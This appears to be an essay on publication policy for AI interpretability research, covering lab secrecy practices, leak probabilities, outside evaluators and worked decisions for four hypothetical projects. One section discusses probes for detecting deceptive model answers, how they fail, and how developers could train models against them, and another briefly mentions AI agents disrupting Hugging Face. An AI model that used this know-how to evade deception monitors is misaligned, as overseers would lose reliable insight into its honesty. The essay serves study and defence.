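Conjecture kept most secrets from most of its staff because, in its words, "trust does not scale". If each person independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, then *n* people all keep it with probability *pⁿ*. The last column of the table is Conjecture's calculation, and the other columns use the same formula for smaller groups.

| Chance that one person keeps the secret | All 5 people | All 10 people | All 30 people |
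| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Dividing a company into small groups limits how much leaks, but does not make a leak less likely. Suppose a company has six secrets and 30 people, each with a 95% chance of leaking nothing. If everyone knows all six secrets, and anyone who leaks reveals everything they know, each secret has a 21% chance of being kept. If six teams of five each know only their own secret, that chance rises to 77%. The chance that nothing leaks is 21% in both cases, but on average 4.6 secrets are kept with separate teams, compared with 1.3 without.

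Larger groups are less likely to keep a secret. By the same formula, a closed network of 100 people, such as the one Nate Soares hoped for, would have only a 37% chance of keeping a secret even if each member were 99% reliable.

These figures probably overstate the harm, since telling one friend is much less serious than publishing. They also don't account for how long the secret must be kept. Conjecture noted that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, so a laboratory that only wants a six-month delay can share the secret with more people.

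### What critics said, and what became of the policy

People who commented on Conjecture's post mostly welcomed it but expected the process to be slow. One said that outside advisers who seem likely to answer in days often take months, and suggested that they agree in advance to vote within, for example, one month. The same commenter worried that the coordinator would be a bottleneck, and suggested same-day answers to questions about sharing a private project, a limit of two days for requests to add someone to a secret one, and a limit of five working days for requests to change a project's level.

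The commenter also disliked giving one person every secret. Leahy would have nobody to discuss company-wide strategy decisions with, because no one else would know all the facts. The commenter suggested that two people should know everything.

Another commenter noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because every member has to agree. By the same formula as for leaks, if each member has a 95% chance of agreeing, a team of five agrees unanimously 77% of the time and a group of 30 only 21% of the time. A secret that spreads inside the company is therefore more likely to leak and less likely to be released by agreement. Replacing unanimity with a majority vote, or with a single decision-maker whom several members together can overrule, would fix the problem with releases but leave the risk of leaks unchanged.

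Another gap in the rules is that nobody has to estimate a project's benefit to alignment. Conjecture clearly cared about this benefit, since one of its worked examples lets staff freely discuss an idea that helps alignment and is unlikely to help capabilities. But the questions that the coordinator and project leader must consider when they assign a level don't include it. There is also no set date for reconsidering a project that starts as secret, apart from the quarterly check of its access document.

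A commenter asked for an update after six months, but noted that Conjecture might struggle to give one without leaking information. In early 2023 Wasil and colleagues still described the policy as current. Conjecture has not said publicly how often it used the outside approvers or whether it kept the rules, and outsiders don't know if the policy is still in force. The procedure is useful as a template, but there is no evidence about how well it worked.

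### Choosing the reviewer

Conjecture gave most of the power to one executive. Wasil and colleagues instead propose a board with at least one member each from a laboratory's technical safety, governance and security teams. The members would first skim each paper's abstract and exempt most papers from further review. For the rest, they would write a recommendation to the company's leaders, who could publish the paper, withhold it, or publish it with details removed.

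They expected the workload to be manageable. OpenAI's research index listed 18 publications for 2022, and they thought a board would probably send only 3 to 10 major decisions to a full review. A deadline of about two weeks would limit delays. They also wanted researchers to contact the board before starting a project, when changing direction is easier.

The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledge. Board members who object to a paper that their employer is excited about may fear retaliation. The proposal also includes questionnaires, because checklists have reduced accidents in aviation and surgery, but these can become a formality that researchers fill in after deciding what they want to do. The board would consider the company's commercial interests as well as the risk of catastrophe. If its recommendation combines the two, later readers won't be able to tell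 which one decided the matter.

The people best able to judge whether an interpretability finding would help capabilities are those who train large models, but they are also the most likely to use it. Conjecture advised its staff to be especially careful around capabilities engineers. A laboratory could ask a former capabilities engineer who now works on safety, or show a current one only the specific claim in question, such as "an extra operation that copies the previous token", without the experiments behind it. Neither option is perfect, but a board with no experience of training models would miss the kind of detail that made the induction-head work useful to model designers.

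For independent researchers, who have no review board, Hobbhahn and Chan recommend asking someone more senior when in doubt. The advice then depends heavily on whom the researcher knows, because senior people disagree widely about the threshold. Asking two people with different views would be safer than asking one. In the 2019 survey by Leibowicz and colleagues, researchers who disagreed about whether to restrict publication agreed that any restrictions should follow common standards rather than a different process at each organisation, but seven years later they still have no such standards.

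### What the large developers do

Outsiders know about Anthropic's procedure mainly from a comment that Olah, a co-founder of the company, wrote in March 2023 or earlier. He said Anthropic regards no research area as automatically safe to publish. For each release, it weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities. Difficult cases go to a formal infohazard review. He declined to describe what the company considers safe, because he thought a detailed discussion would be irresponsible.

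The refusal is reasonable, but Anthropic could disclose who sits on the review, how many papers the review has delayed, and whether it has ever overruled the interpretability team, without revealing its criteria. Without this information, outsiders can't tell a demanding review from a very lenient one. The comment is also more than three years old, so it doesn't establish what the company does now.

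In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a stricter default of keeping new research private unless somebody made a specific case for releasing it. People outside MIRI still believed this was its practice in 2023, but they were relying on memory. MIRI has since moved most of its effort to policy and public communication, so the rule probably matters less now.

Defaults matter because many findings never get a proper decision. If everyone is too busy to argue for publishing a result, it stays private under MIRI's rule but goes online in an ordinary academic group. Anthropic's case-by-case approach avoids both defaults, but someone has to assess each result, and a minor paper by a junior researcher may get very little attention.

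By 2022, Google DeepMind had an internal committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, according to Wasil and colleagues. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made publication harder. Elbalad News summarised a version of the story that drew on seven current and former researchers. Its article, *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a requirement that several people approve each paper. Some researchers left, and one said that being unable to publish ends a research career.

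According to ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*, the company disputed part of this picture by pointing out that it still published hundreds of papers, while insiders said that publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible. Substantial interpretability work could still come out, as Gemma Scope 2 did eight months later, though it concerned an open model. Google DeepMind has not publicly confirmed whether the embargo still applies.

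OpenAI has published no comparable set of rules. Its best-known decision after GPT-2 came in March 2023, when it omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, dataset and training method from the GPT-4 technical report. Wasil and colleagues quote the company's explanation, which cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Either reason alone could have justified the decision, and OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave to each.

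### When commercial secrecy looks like caution

A company that withholds research to protect its profits may usually behave like one that withholds it to slow down AI. The profit motive is strong. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas explains that a drug company can patent a discovery and then publish it safely, while an AI company usually gains little from disclosure. The standard warning is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid it for them.

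The article reports a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team of all 317 private AI companies worth more than a billion dollars at any time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had produced five or more papers. However, the study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where companies publish much of their interpretability research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, thinks the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or model parameters for others to check the work.

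Companies have also become more secretive about how they build models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). People who worry about capabilities may welcome some of this secrecy, because when a developer keeps a better architecture to itself, rivals get it later, even if the developer's motive is commercial. The bad cases are those in which a company cites safety as its reason for withholding something that would have made other people safer.

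Companies can also have commercial reasons to publish. Wasil and colleagues note that papers attract investors and talented researchers. Releasing impressive interpretability research may therefore benefit the company too, so a decision to publish is no better evidence of good intentions than a decision to withhold.

Outsiders can learn most from the situations in which the two motives lead to different decisions.

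| Situation | A cautious company | A company protecting its advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A result makes its own model look bad and contains no useful method | Publishes | Withholds |
| A finding would make training cheaper | Withholds it and limits its use inside the company | Withholds it and uses it |
| A detector would help rivals audit their models | Shares it privately with their safety teams | Keeps it |
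| Another group publishes the same finding | Releases its own version, since secrecy no longer helps | Stays silent if the details still give it an edge |

The second row is the least reliable. Wasil and colleagues argue that secrecy can widen the lead of a safety-conscious laboratory and give it more time for safety research. They admit that this depends on the leading companies being relatively responsible, but the companies are poor judges of their own responsibility. A company that considers itself safety-conscious would use the finding in secret and sincerely describe the secrecy as caution.

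The reports about Google DeepMind include a good example of the first row. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. Such a comparison doesn't show anyone how to build a stronger system, so if the claims are accurate, it is very unlikely that the company withheld the work to avoid speeding up capabilities.

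Google DeepMind also reportedly blocked a study of security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because the paper might have looked hostile. A person close to Google DeepMind told reporters that it does publish security research, after giving the affected company a chance to fix the problem. Both accounts are plausible. Knowing when Google DeepMind told OpenAI, when OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and when the paper came out would do much to show which is right. If the paper stayed private long after the fix, responsible disclosure does not explain the delay.

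### A record that outsiders can check

A laboratory could make such questions answerable by recording its reasons when it decides. Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers who decide against publishing should still write the paper, add a short "security statement" explaining the decision, and store both in an encrypted, timestamped repository. When another team publishes sufficiently similar work, the laboratory would release its paper and the statement. If no such work appears within a set period, the laboratory may publish anyway.

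In the seventeenth century, the physicist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*, so that he could later unscramble it to prove he had the law first. A modern laboratory could similarly publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that states its reasons. Even a tiny change to the document would produce a different code, so once the document was released, anyone could confirm that the laboratory had not rewritten it.

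The scheme gives researchers some credit for work they can't publish, which removes one of their reasons to resist secrecy. But two papers that appear together will probably share the citations, someone has to decide what counts as similar enough, and useful safety findings may come out later than they should. Its proposers suggest letting researchers appeal for an exemption. A more serious problem is that the laboratory chooses what goes into the repository, so it could deposit the decisions that make it look careful and leave out the embarrassing ones.

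An interpretability team's statement should also name the people who made the decision and specify whether any of them were responsible for products or sales. The team should state whether the company is using the finding in its own models and give a date for reconsidering the decision. Safety reasons and competitive reasons should go in separate boxes, so that a company with both has to disclose both.

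Somebody outside the company would then have to compare the record with what the company withheld. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators see roughly as much of its internal systems as its own risk teams can, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. An evaluator with such access could ask to see every interpretability paper the company had delayed for more than six months and the reasons for each delay, then publish the totals.

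Giving evaluators access is of limited use if the company controls what they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over publication because they worry about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, another account of the same Reuters report, gives each company's position. Anthropic keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, but says the evaluators choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. OpenAI says it does not insist on editing whole texts but usually removes confidential information.

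It is hard to separate edits to a report's presentation from edits to its message. When OpenAI prepared the final report on the incident in which AI agents disrupted Hugging Face, it changed the structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. That is reassuring about the conclusions, but emphasis affects what readers remember, and only people who saw both versions can judge how much the emphasis changed.

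РБК-Украина adds that the information companies consider a trade secret often overlaps with information about risk. The companies are also considering barring evaluators from working for several competing laboratories at once. This would protect secrets but prevent any single evaluator from noticing that one laboratory withholds far more safety research than another. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent evaluation, wide access to models and protection from retaliation. The voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent checks but does not specify how evaluators should carry them out.

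A company could reasonably keep the right to remove technical details, as long as the evaluator may state how much the company removed and whether the removals affect the conclusions. The evaluator should also be free to say publicly, in one sentence and without approval, that it disagrees with the company's reasons for withholding something, because that statement reveals no method.

Employees are the remaining check because they know which papers their managers stopped, but their contracts may discourage them from saying so. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that in autumn 2026 some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain protested against a clause that bars them for life from criticising the company. A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has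 removed the post-employment restriction for new hires but has not changed existing contracts.

British law cancels any such term where it would prevent a protected disclosure, for example about a danger to health and safety. A researcher whose paper on probes has been in review for a year would have trouble showing that a complaint about the delay qualifies. One employee told the Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause would intimidate people. A laboratory that wants outsiders to believe it withholds research out of caution could start by letting former staff say so when they think it has other reasons.

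## Four worked publication decisions

Suppose a laboratory has finished four interpretability projects and must decide what to do with each. The projects and their numbers are invented for illustration.

The table shows the laboratory's final record. The first two rows give how much sooner each field would make the same progress if the laboratory published everything than if it told nobody.

| | Circuit in a small open model | Deception probe | Weakness in attention | Whole-network explainer |
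| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit to alignment | Half a day | Two weeks | 30% chance of three months | Unknown, possibly very large |
| Effect on capabilities | An hour | A day | 50% chance of two months | Unknown, possibly very large |
| Other harms | None found | Developers train against it; users trust it too much | None found | People strip safeguards from open models |
| Time to rediscovery | Weeks | Three to six months | Two months for developers, three for safety researchers | Six to twelve months |
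| Form of release | Everything, publicly | Everything except one family of tests | Private draft to five people | Tool to outside auditors; findings to everyone |
| Reviewer | One colleague | A monitoring engineer and an outside examiner | A former capabilities engineer and a safety researcher | A panel with an outside majority |
| Reconsider | After a year | After six months | After two months | Every month |

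### Another circuit in a small open model

Two researchers work out how an open model with a billion parameters tracks the brackets it still has to close. It does this with a familiar mechanism, a few attention heads that copy information from earlier tokens.

Withholding this work would achieve almost nothing. Anthropic has offered a free library for tracing circuits in popular open models since May 2025, so a student interested in brackets could repeat it in a few weeks.

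The benefit is small too. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* reported that experienced academics often find the field's aims overly ambitious, and hoped that published results would change their minds. One bracket circuit won't change many minds. But half a day of alignment progress is twelve times an hour of capabilities progress, so even a reviewer with a threshold of 10 would publish.

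One colleague reads the draft in an afternoon, including the appendices, to check that no control experiment changed the architecture or the training. The smeared induction heads were such a control, and if this paper has one, the draft should go to somebody who has trained large models. The decision might also change if the circuit made the model refuse dangerous requests, in which case the laboratory would leave out any ready-made software for switching the circuit off.

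### A probe for deceptive answers

This project consists of a probe, the labelled answers used to train it, its error rates and four families of test scenarios. An architecture designer would learn very little from any of it. The main danger is that developers will train their models against the probe, so a reviewer might want to withhold the training data.

Recent evidence suggests this would be a mistake. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for lies and deception. The team asked three open models the same factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character instructions, because otherwise a probe could score well just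 by detecting the instructions. Many of the probes failed, especially in this version of the test.

The team also built three tests to find out what the probes were detecting instead of truth. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the bracket rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will rate the wrong answer as the honest one. The other two tests separated truth from what the model was likely to output and from what its character believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

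All eight probes were simple linear classifiers that differed mainly in their training data. Someone with only a probe could discover that it fails, but would need the training data to see why and to train a better one. Von Klinski and colleagues released their own data and code, along with a new probe that passed all three tests. Outside researchers need to check that probe too, because the same team designed the tests and because its training data, like the bracket test, included answers that conflict with instructions.

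The laboratory therefore publishes the probe, the training data and the error rates. It holds back one whole family of test scenarios and gives it to an independent examiner. It puts the labelled answers in a password-protected archive and prints the password next to the link. Entering the password takes a human reader a few seconds, and the protection keeps the text out of most automatic collections of training data.

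The paper also has to define a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when acting as its default assistant, even if the model is playing a character. A company that ran a detector that used this definition on a storytelling chatbot would get constant alarms.

After six months, the examiner tests the probe on the newest models using the reserved scenarios. Suppose it catches planted lies in the published scenarios but misses them in the reserved ones. Either developers have trained against the probe, or it never worked on that kind of lie. The examiner can tell which by repeating the test on a model trained before publication. If the probe misses the lies in that model too, it never worked on them, and the original claims were too strong.

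### A weakness in attention that suggests a cheaper design

The researchers explain why many attention heads waste computation on long texts, and any engineer who reads the explanation will think of a more efficient design. The reviewers estimate a 30% chance that the explanation will help safety researchers, who would otherwise get it three months later. They estimate a 50% chance that the design will work in large models, in which case publishing the explanation would give developers the design two months sooner.

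Expected alignment gain: 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 months

Expected capability gain: 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 months

Full publication is worth 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 if a month of each counts equally, and 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 if a month of capabilities counts half as much.

The laboratory could instead share the explanation with a trusted group. Suppose this keeps 60% of the alignment benefit and 10% of the capability effect. With equal weights, it is worth 0.54 − 0.10 = +0.44 if nothing leaks. A leak makes it equivalent to full publication, at −0.1. If each member has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, all five members of a small group keep it 77% of the time, so the expected value is

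0.774 × 0.44 + 0.226 × (−0.1) ≈ +0.32.

In a larger group of 20 people, the chance that everyone keeps the secret is only 36%, and the value of telling them falls to about +0.09. The next table repeats the calculation with other weights, and telling nobody has a value of zero in every row.

| Cost of a capabilities month, in alignment months | Publish | Tell 5 people | Tell 20 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
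| 0.5 | +0.40 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| 1 | −0.10 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
| 2 | −1.10 | +0.01 | −0.58 |

A reviewer who uses the lowest weight could reasonably publish just to avoid the work of running a private group. A reviewer who uses the highest weight should not share the research with 20 people, and would gain almost nothing by sharing it with five.

The risk of a leak doesn't affect the choice between sharing with the group and publishing in full, because a leak would at worst lead to full publication. Sharing with the group is better whenever a capabilities month outweighs 0.4 alignment months. The risk does affect whether the laboratory should tell anybody. If capabilities months and alignment months count equally, the group could grow to 32 people before telling nobody became the better choice.

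This assumes that a leak reaches everyone. A leak that reaches only a developer's training team is worse than a public one, because it has the whole capability effect without the rest of the alignment benefit, which gives 0.54 − 1.0 = −0.46. Telling five people is then worth +0.24, and telling 20 is worth −0.14.

A small group may also do less with the explanation. If five people produced only 30% of the alignment benefit, telling them would be worth +0.11, about the same as telling 20 people who produced 60%. The laboratory should invite the people it expects to use the explanation, rather than first choosing how many to invite.

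So the answer depends on the relative weight of the two kinds of progress and on the size of the group, and the laboratory is unsure about both. The weight is a judgement about the future of AI, and the right size depends on how reliable people are, which nobody has measured. The answer is also sensitive to the estimates about the finding, since raising the chance that it helps safety researchers from 30% to 40% changes the result from −0.1 to +0.2, and few reviewers could justify choosing one of those percentages over the other.

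Researchers reported attention sinks, the heavy weighting of unimportant tokens, in language models in 2023. According to *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), other work from 2023 found something similar in image models, and two more proposals that year modified attention in ways that could reduce the problem. With others so close to the same idea, withholding the first finding would probably have delayed their work by months at most.

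The 2025 paper's own design adds a gate, which multiplies an attention head's output by a score that depends on the current input. A head with nothing useful to add can then output almost nothing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. On texts of 128,000 tokens, longer than those in training, the gated model scored 58.8 on a standard test, compared with 31.7 for the ordinary model. These are large gains, but the model had only 15 billion parameters, and developers now deploy models that have different architectures and handle longer texts.

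*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that observations of sinks motivated the gated designs. Qwen3-Next, a later open model, uses one of these designs. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that it was still unclear why removing sinks produced gains. Developers adopted the gate without a settled explanation, so they may need the laboratory's explanation less than its reviewers assume. If half of the expected capability gain would have arrived anyway, full publication is worth +0.4, the same as if a capabilities month counted half.

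The laboratory would find it difficult to publish the explanation and leave out the improvement. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) explains the unusually large activations that often accompany attention sinks, and uses the same understanding to improve models. Its method beat gating in tests after fine-tuning, though the comparison may be unfair to gating, which its designers built in from the start of training. Potts wants interpretability researchers to look for more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, so laboratories may face this decision more often.

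With equal weights, the laboratory chooses a group of five and reconsiders after two months. The reviewers estimate that if the design works, developers will have it by then. Publishing will then do little harm, and may still get the explanation to some safety researchers sooner.

### A tool that explains a whole network

The last project comes from the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*. One commenter asked another to imagine a tool that explains an entire network in clear statements about specific parts, such as what a given attention head is doing. Would they publish it to the whole world, or keep it private or semi-private for a while?

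The person who replied thought the case was unclear and unrepresentative. They argued that the main benefit of publishing interpretability research is to speed up the field, and somebody with this tool has basically "solved interp". They compared it to publishing capabilities research in order to reach AGI (AI as generally capable as a person), which is no longer a reason to publish once someone has found out how to build AGI. Another commenter agreed, but added that interpretability is "unusually impactful capabilities work".

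The reply is right about coordination, teaching newcomers and growing the field. But these benefits mostly lead to better tools, and a laboratory that already has a complete tool hardly needs better ones.

But other developers still can't audit their models without the tool. That is a reason to give them access, which the laboratory can do without publishing, by lending the tool to outside auditors or running it for the developers.

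The laboratory must also check whether the tool explains the whole network. Natural language autoencoders are the closest existing counterpart, but they describe one activation at a time. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), their explanations include verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, and further training doesn't make these less frequent.

Another objection is that such a tool might ignore the activation and only rewrite the text around it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good way to check this, using models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. Three versions of each model, with different training, receive the same user message, so a tool that merely rewrote the message could not tell the versions apart. The experiment also tests whether a tool built for one model still works on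 a fine-tuned copy, which an auditor is more likely to receive.

A laboratory that believes it has solved interpretability should run more of these checks than usual, because people will rely more on its tool. If the checks reveal large gaps, the tool is another partial method and the ordinary reasons for publishing apply.

The effect on capabilities could be very large. Anthropic gives a small example. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. A complete tool might find most faults of this kind. It would also bring researchers close to the level of understanding that Lucius expected to produce massive capability gains.

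Several groups are working in this direction. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* came out in November 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their autoencoders on 7 May 2026. *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, published the same month, uses a single explainer to describe the activations of several models. All of these are far weaker than the imagined tool, but the laboratory shouldn't count on years of secrecy.

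The laboratory can decide separately whether to publish the tool and whether to publish its findings. One commenter in the 2023 discussion suggested that interpretability might settle disagreements about how hard alignment is without making alignment easier, which would still help governments act. The same person thought publication norms should be reconsidered if interpretability results alone could persuade former sceptics of the danger. If this tool finds a hidden goal in a model, the laboratory can publish the finding, the statements that support it and an auditor's confirmation without releasing the software. Publishing findings also partly addresses another commenter's worry that outsiders will assume the worst about a field that stops publishing.

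The laboratory should not make this decision alone, because it would have a strong commercial reason to remain the only developer with the tool. The panel needs to know whether the laboratory's own training teams are using the tool, because if they are, keeping it secret would speed up one company's capabilities.

### A one-page checklist

The researchers fill in the first five lines and the reviewer completes the rest.

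1. **Finding.** State it in one sentence, then list the explanation, code, trained artifacts and test cases separately.
2. **Alignment.** Who would do what with it, how much sooner, and with what probability?
3. **Capabilities.** Who would build what, how much sooner, and with what probability? Include the controls and appendices.
4. **Other harms.** Could people train against it, use it to remove safeguards, or trust it too much? Should any of the text stay out of training data?
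5. **Rediscovery.** Give one date for safety researchers and another for developers, and name the groups that are closest.
6. **Weight.** How many months of alignment progress is a month of capabilities progress worth? Write this down before doing the calculation.
7. **Comparison.** Work out the value of publishing, telling a group and telling nobody. Repeat with half the weight and with double. If the best option changes, record that.
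8. **Form.** Choose a form of release for each part of the project.
9. **Group.** Name each member, what they will do with the finding and what they have promised.
10. **Reviewers.** Which of them has trained a large model? Which has a commercial interest? When must they answer?
11. **Internal use.** Which of the laboratory's own teams may use the finding?
12. **Reconsideration.** Set a date, and name an event that would bring it forward.
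13. **Prediction.** What should happen within a year if the decision is right?

A few words on each line of the page are enough for a bracket circuit. The whole-network explainer would need a longer document, but the page is still a good place to start.

### Signs that a decision was wrong

One bad outcome is a reason to look at the record again, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers made a mistake, because a sensible decision can turn out badly.

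After publishing, the laboratory should look for these signs:

- **Somebody builds on it to make models stronger.** The sign is clearest when a paper credits the finding and reports a gain at more than one model size. People on Twitter noticed H3 in this way, and Lawrence Chan recalls in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that their concern started the conversation behind the 2023 post. The laboratory should also ask engineers about uses that nobody has published.
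- **Published tests improve and reserved tests don't.** Developers may be training against the detector.
- **Nobody does the task on line 2.** If no auditor has used the probe after a year, the laboratory probably overestimated the benefit.

Other signs suggest that the laboratory was wrong to withhold a finding:

- **Another group publishes it early and nothing bad follows.** The secrecy gained little, and safety researchers lost the time.
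- **A safety team elsewhere spends months on a question the finding answers.** The private group was too small or had the wrong members.
- **A developer releases a model with a fault that the withheld tool would have caught.** This is the most serious sign, and the laboratory may be the only organisation able to notice it.
- **The reconsideration date passes without a meeting.** The finding is then private because everyone is busy, and not because anyone still thinks it should be.

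A laboratory can also use the predictions to check its reviewers over many decisions. Suppose the reviewers gave ten different designs a 50% chance each of working in large models, and only one worked. If the estimates were right and the designs' outcomes were independent, one or fewer successes would happen about 1% of the time. The reviewers should therefore lower their estimates and publish more. However, they can only score designs that somebody has tried, and the ones they kept secret may never be tested.
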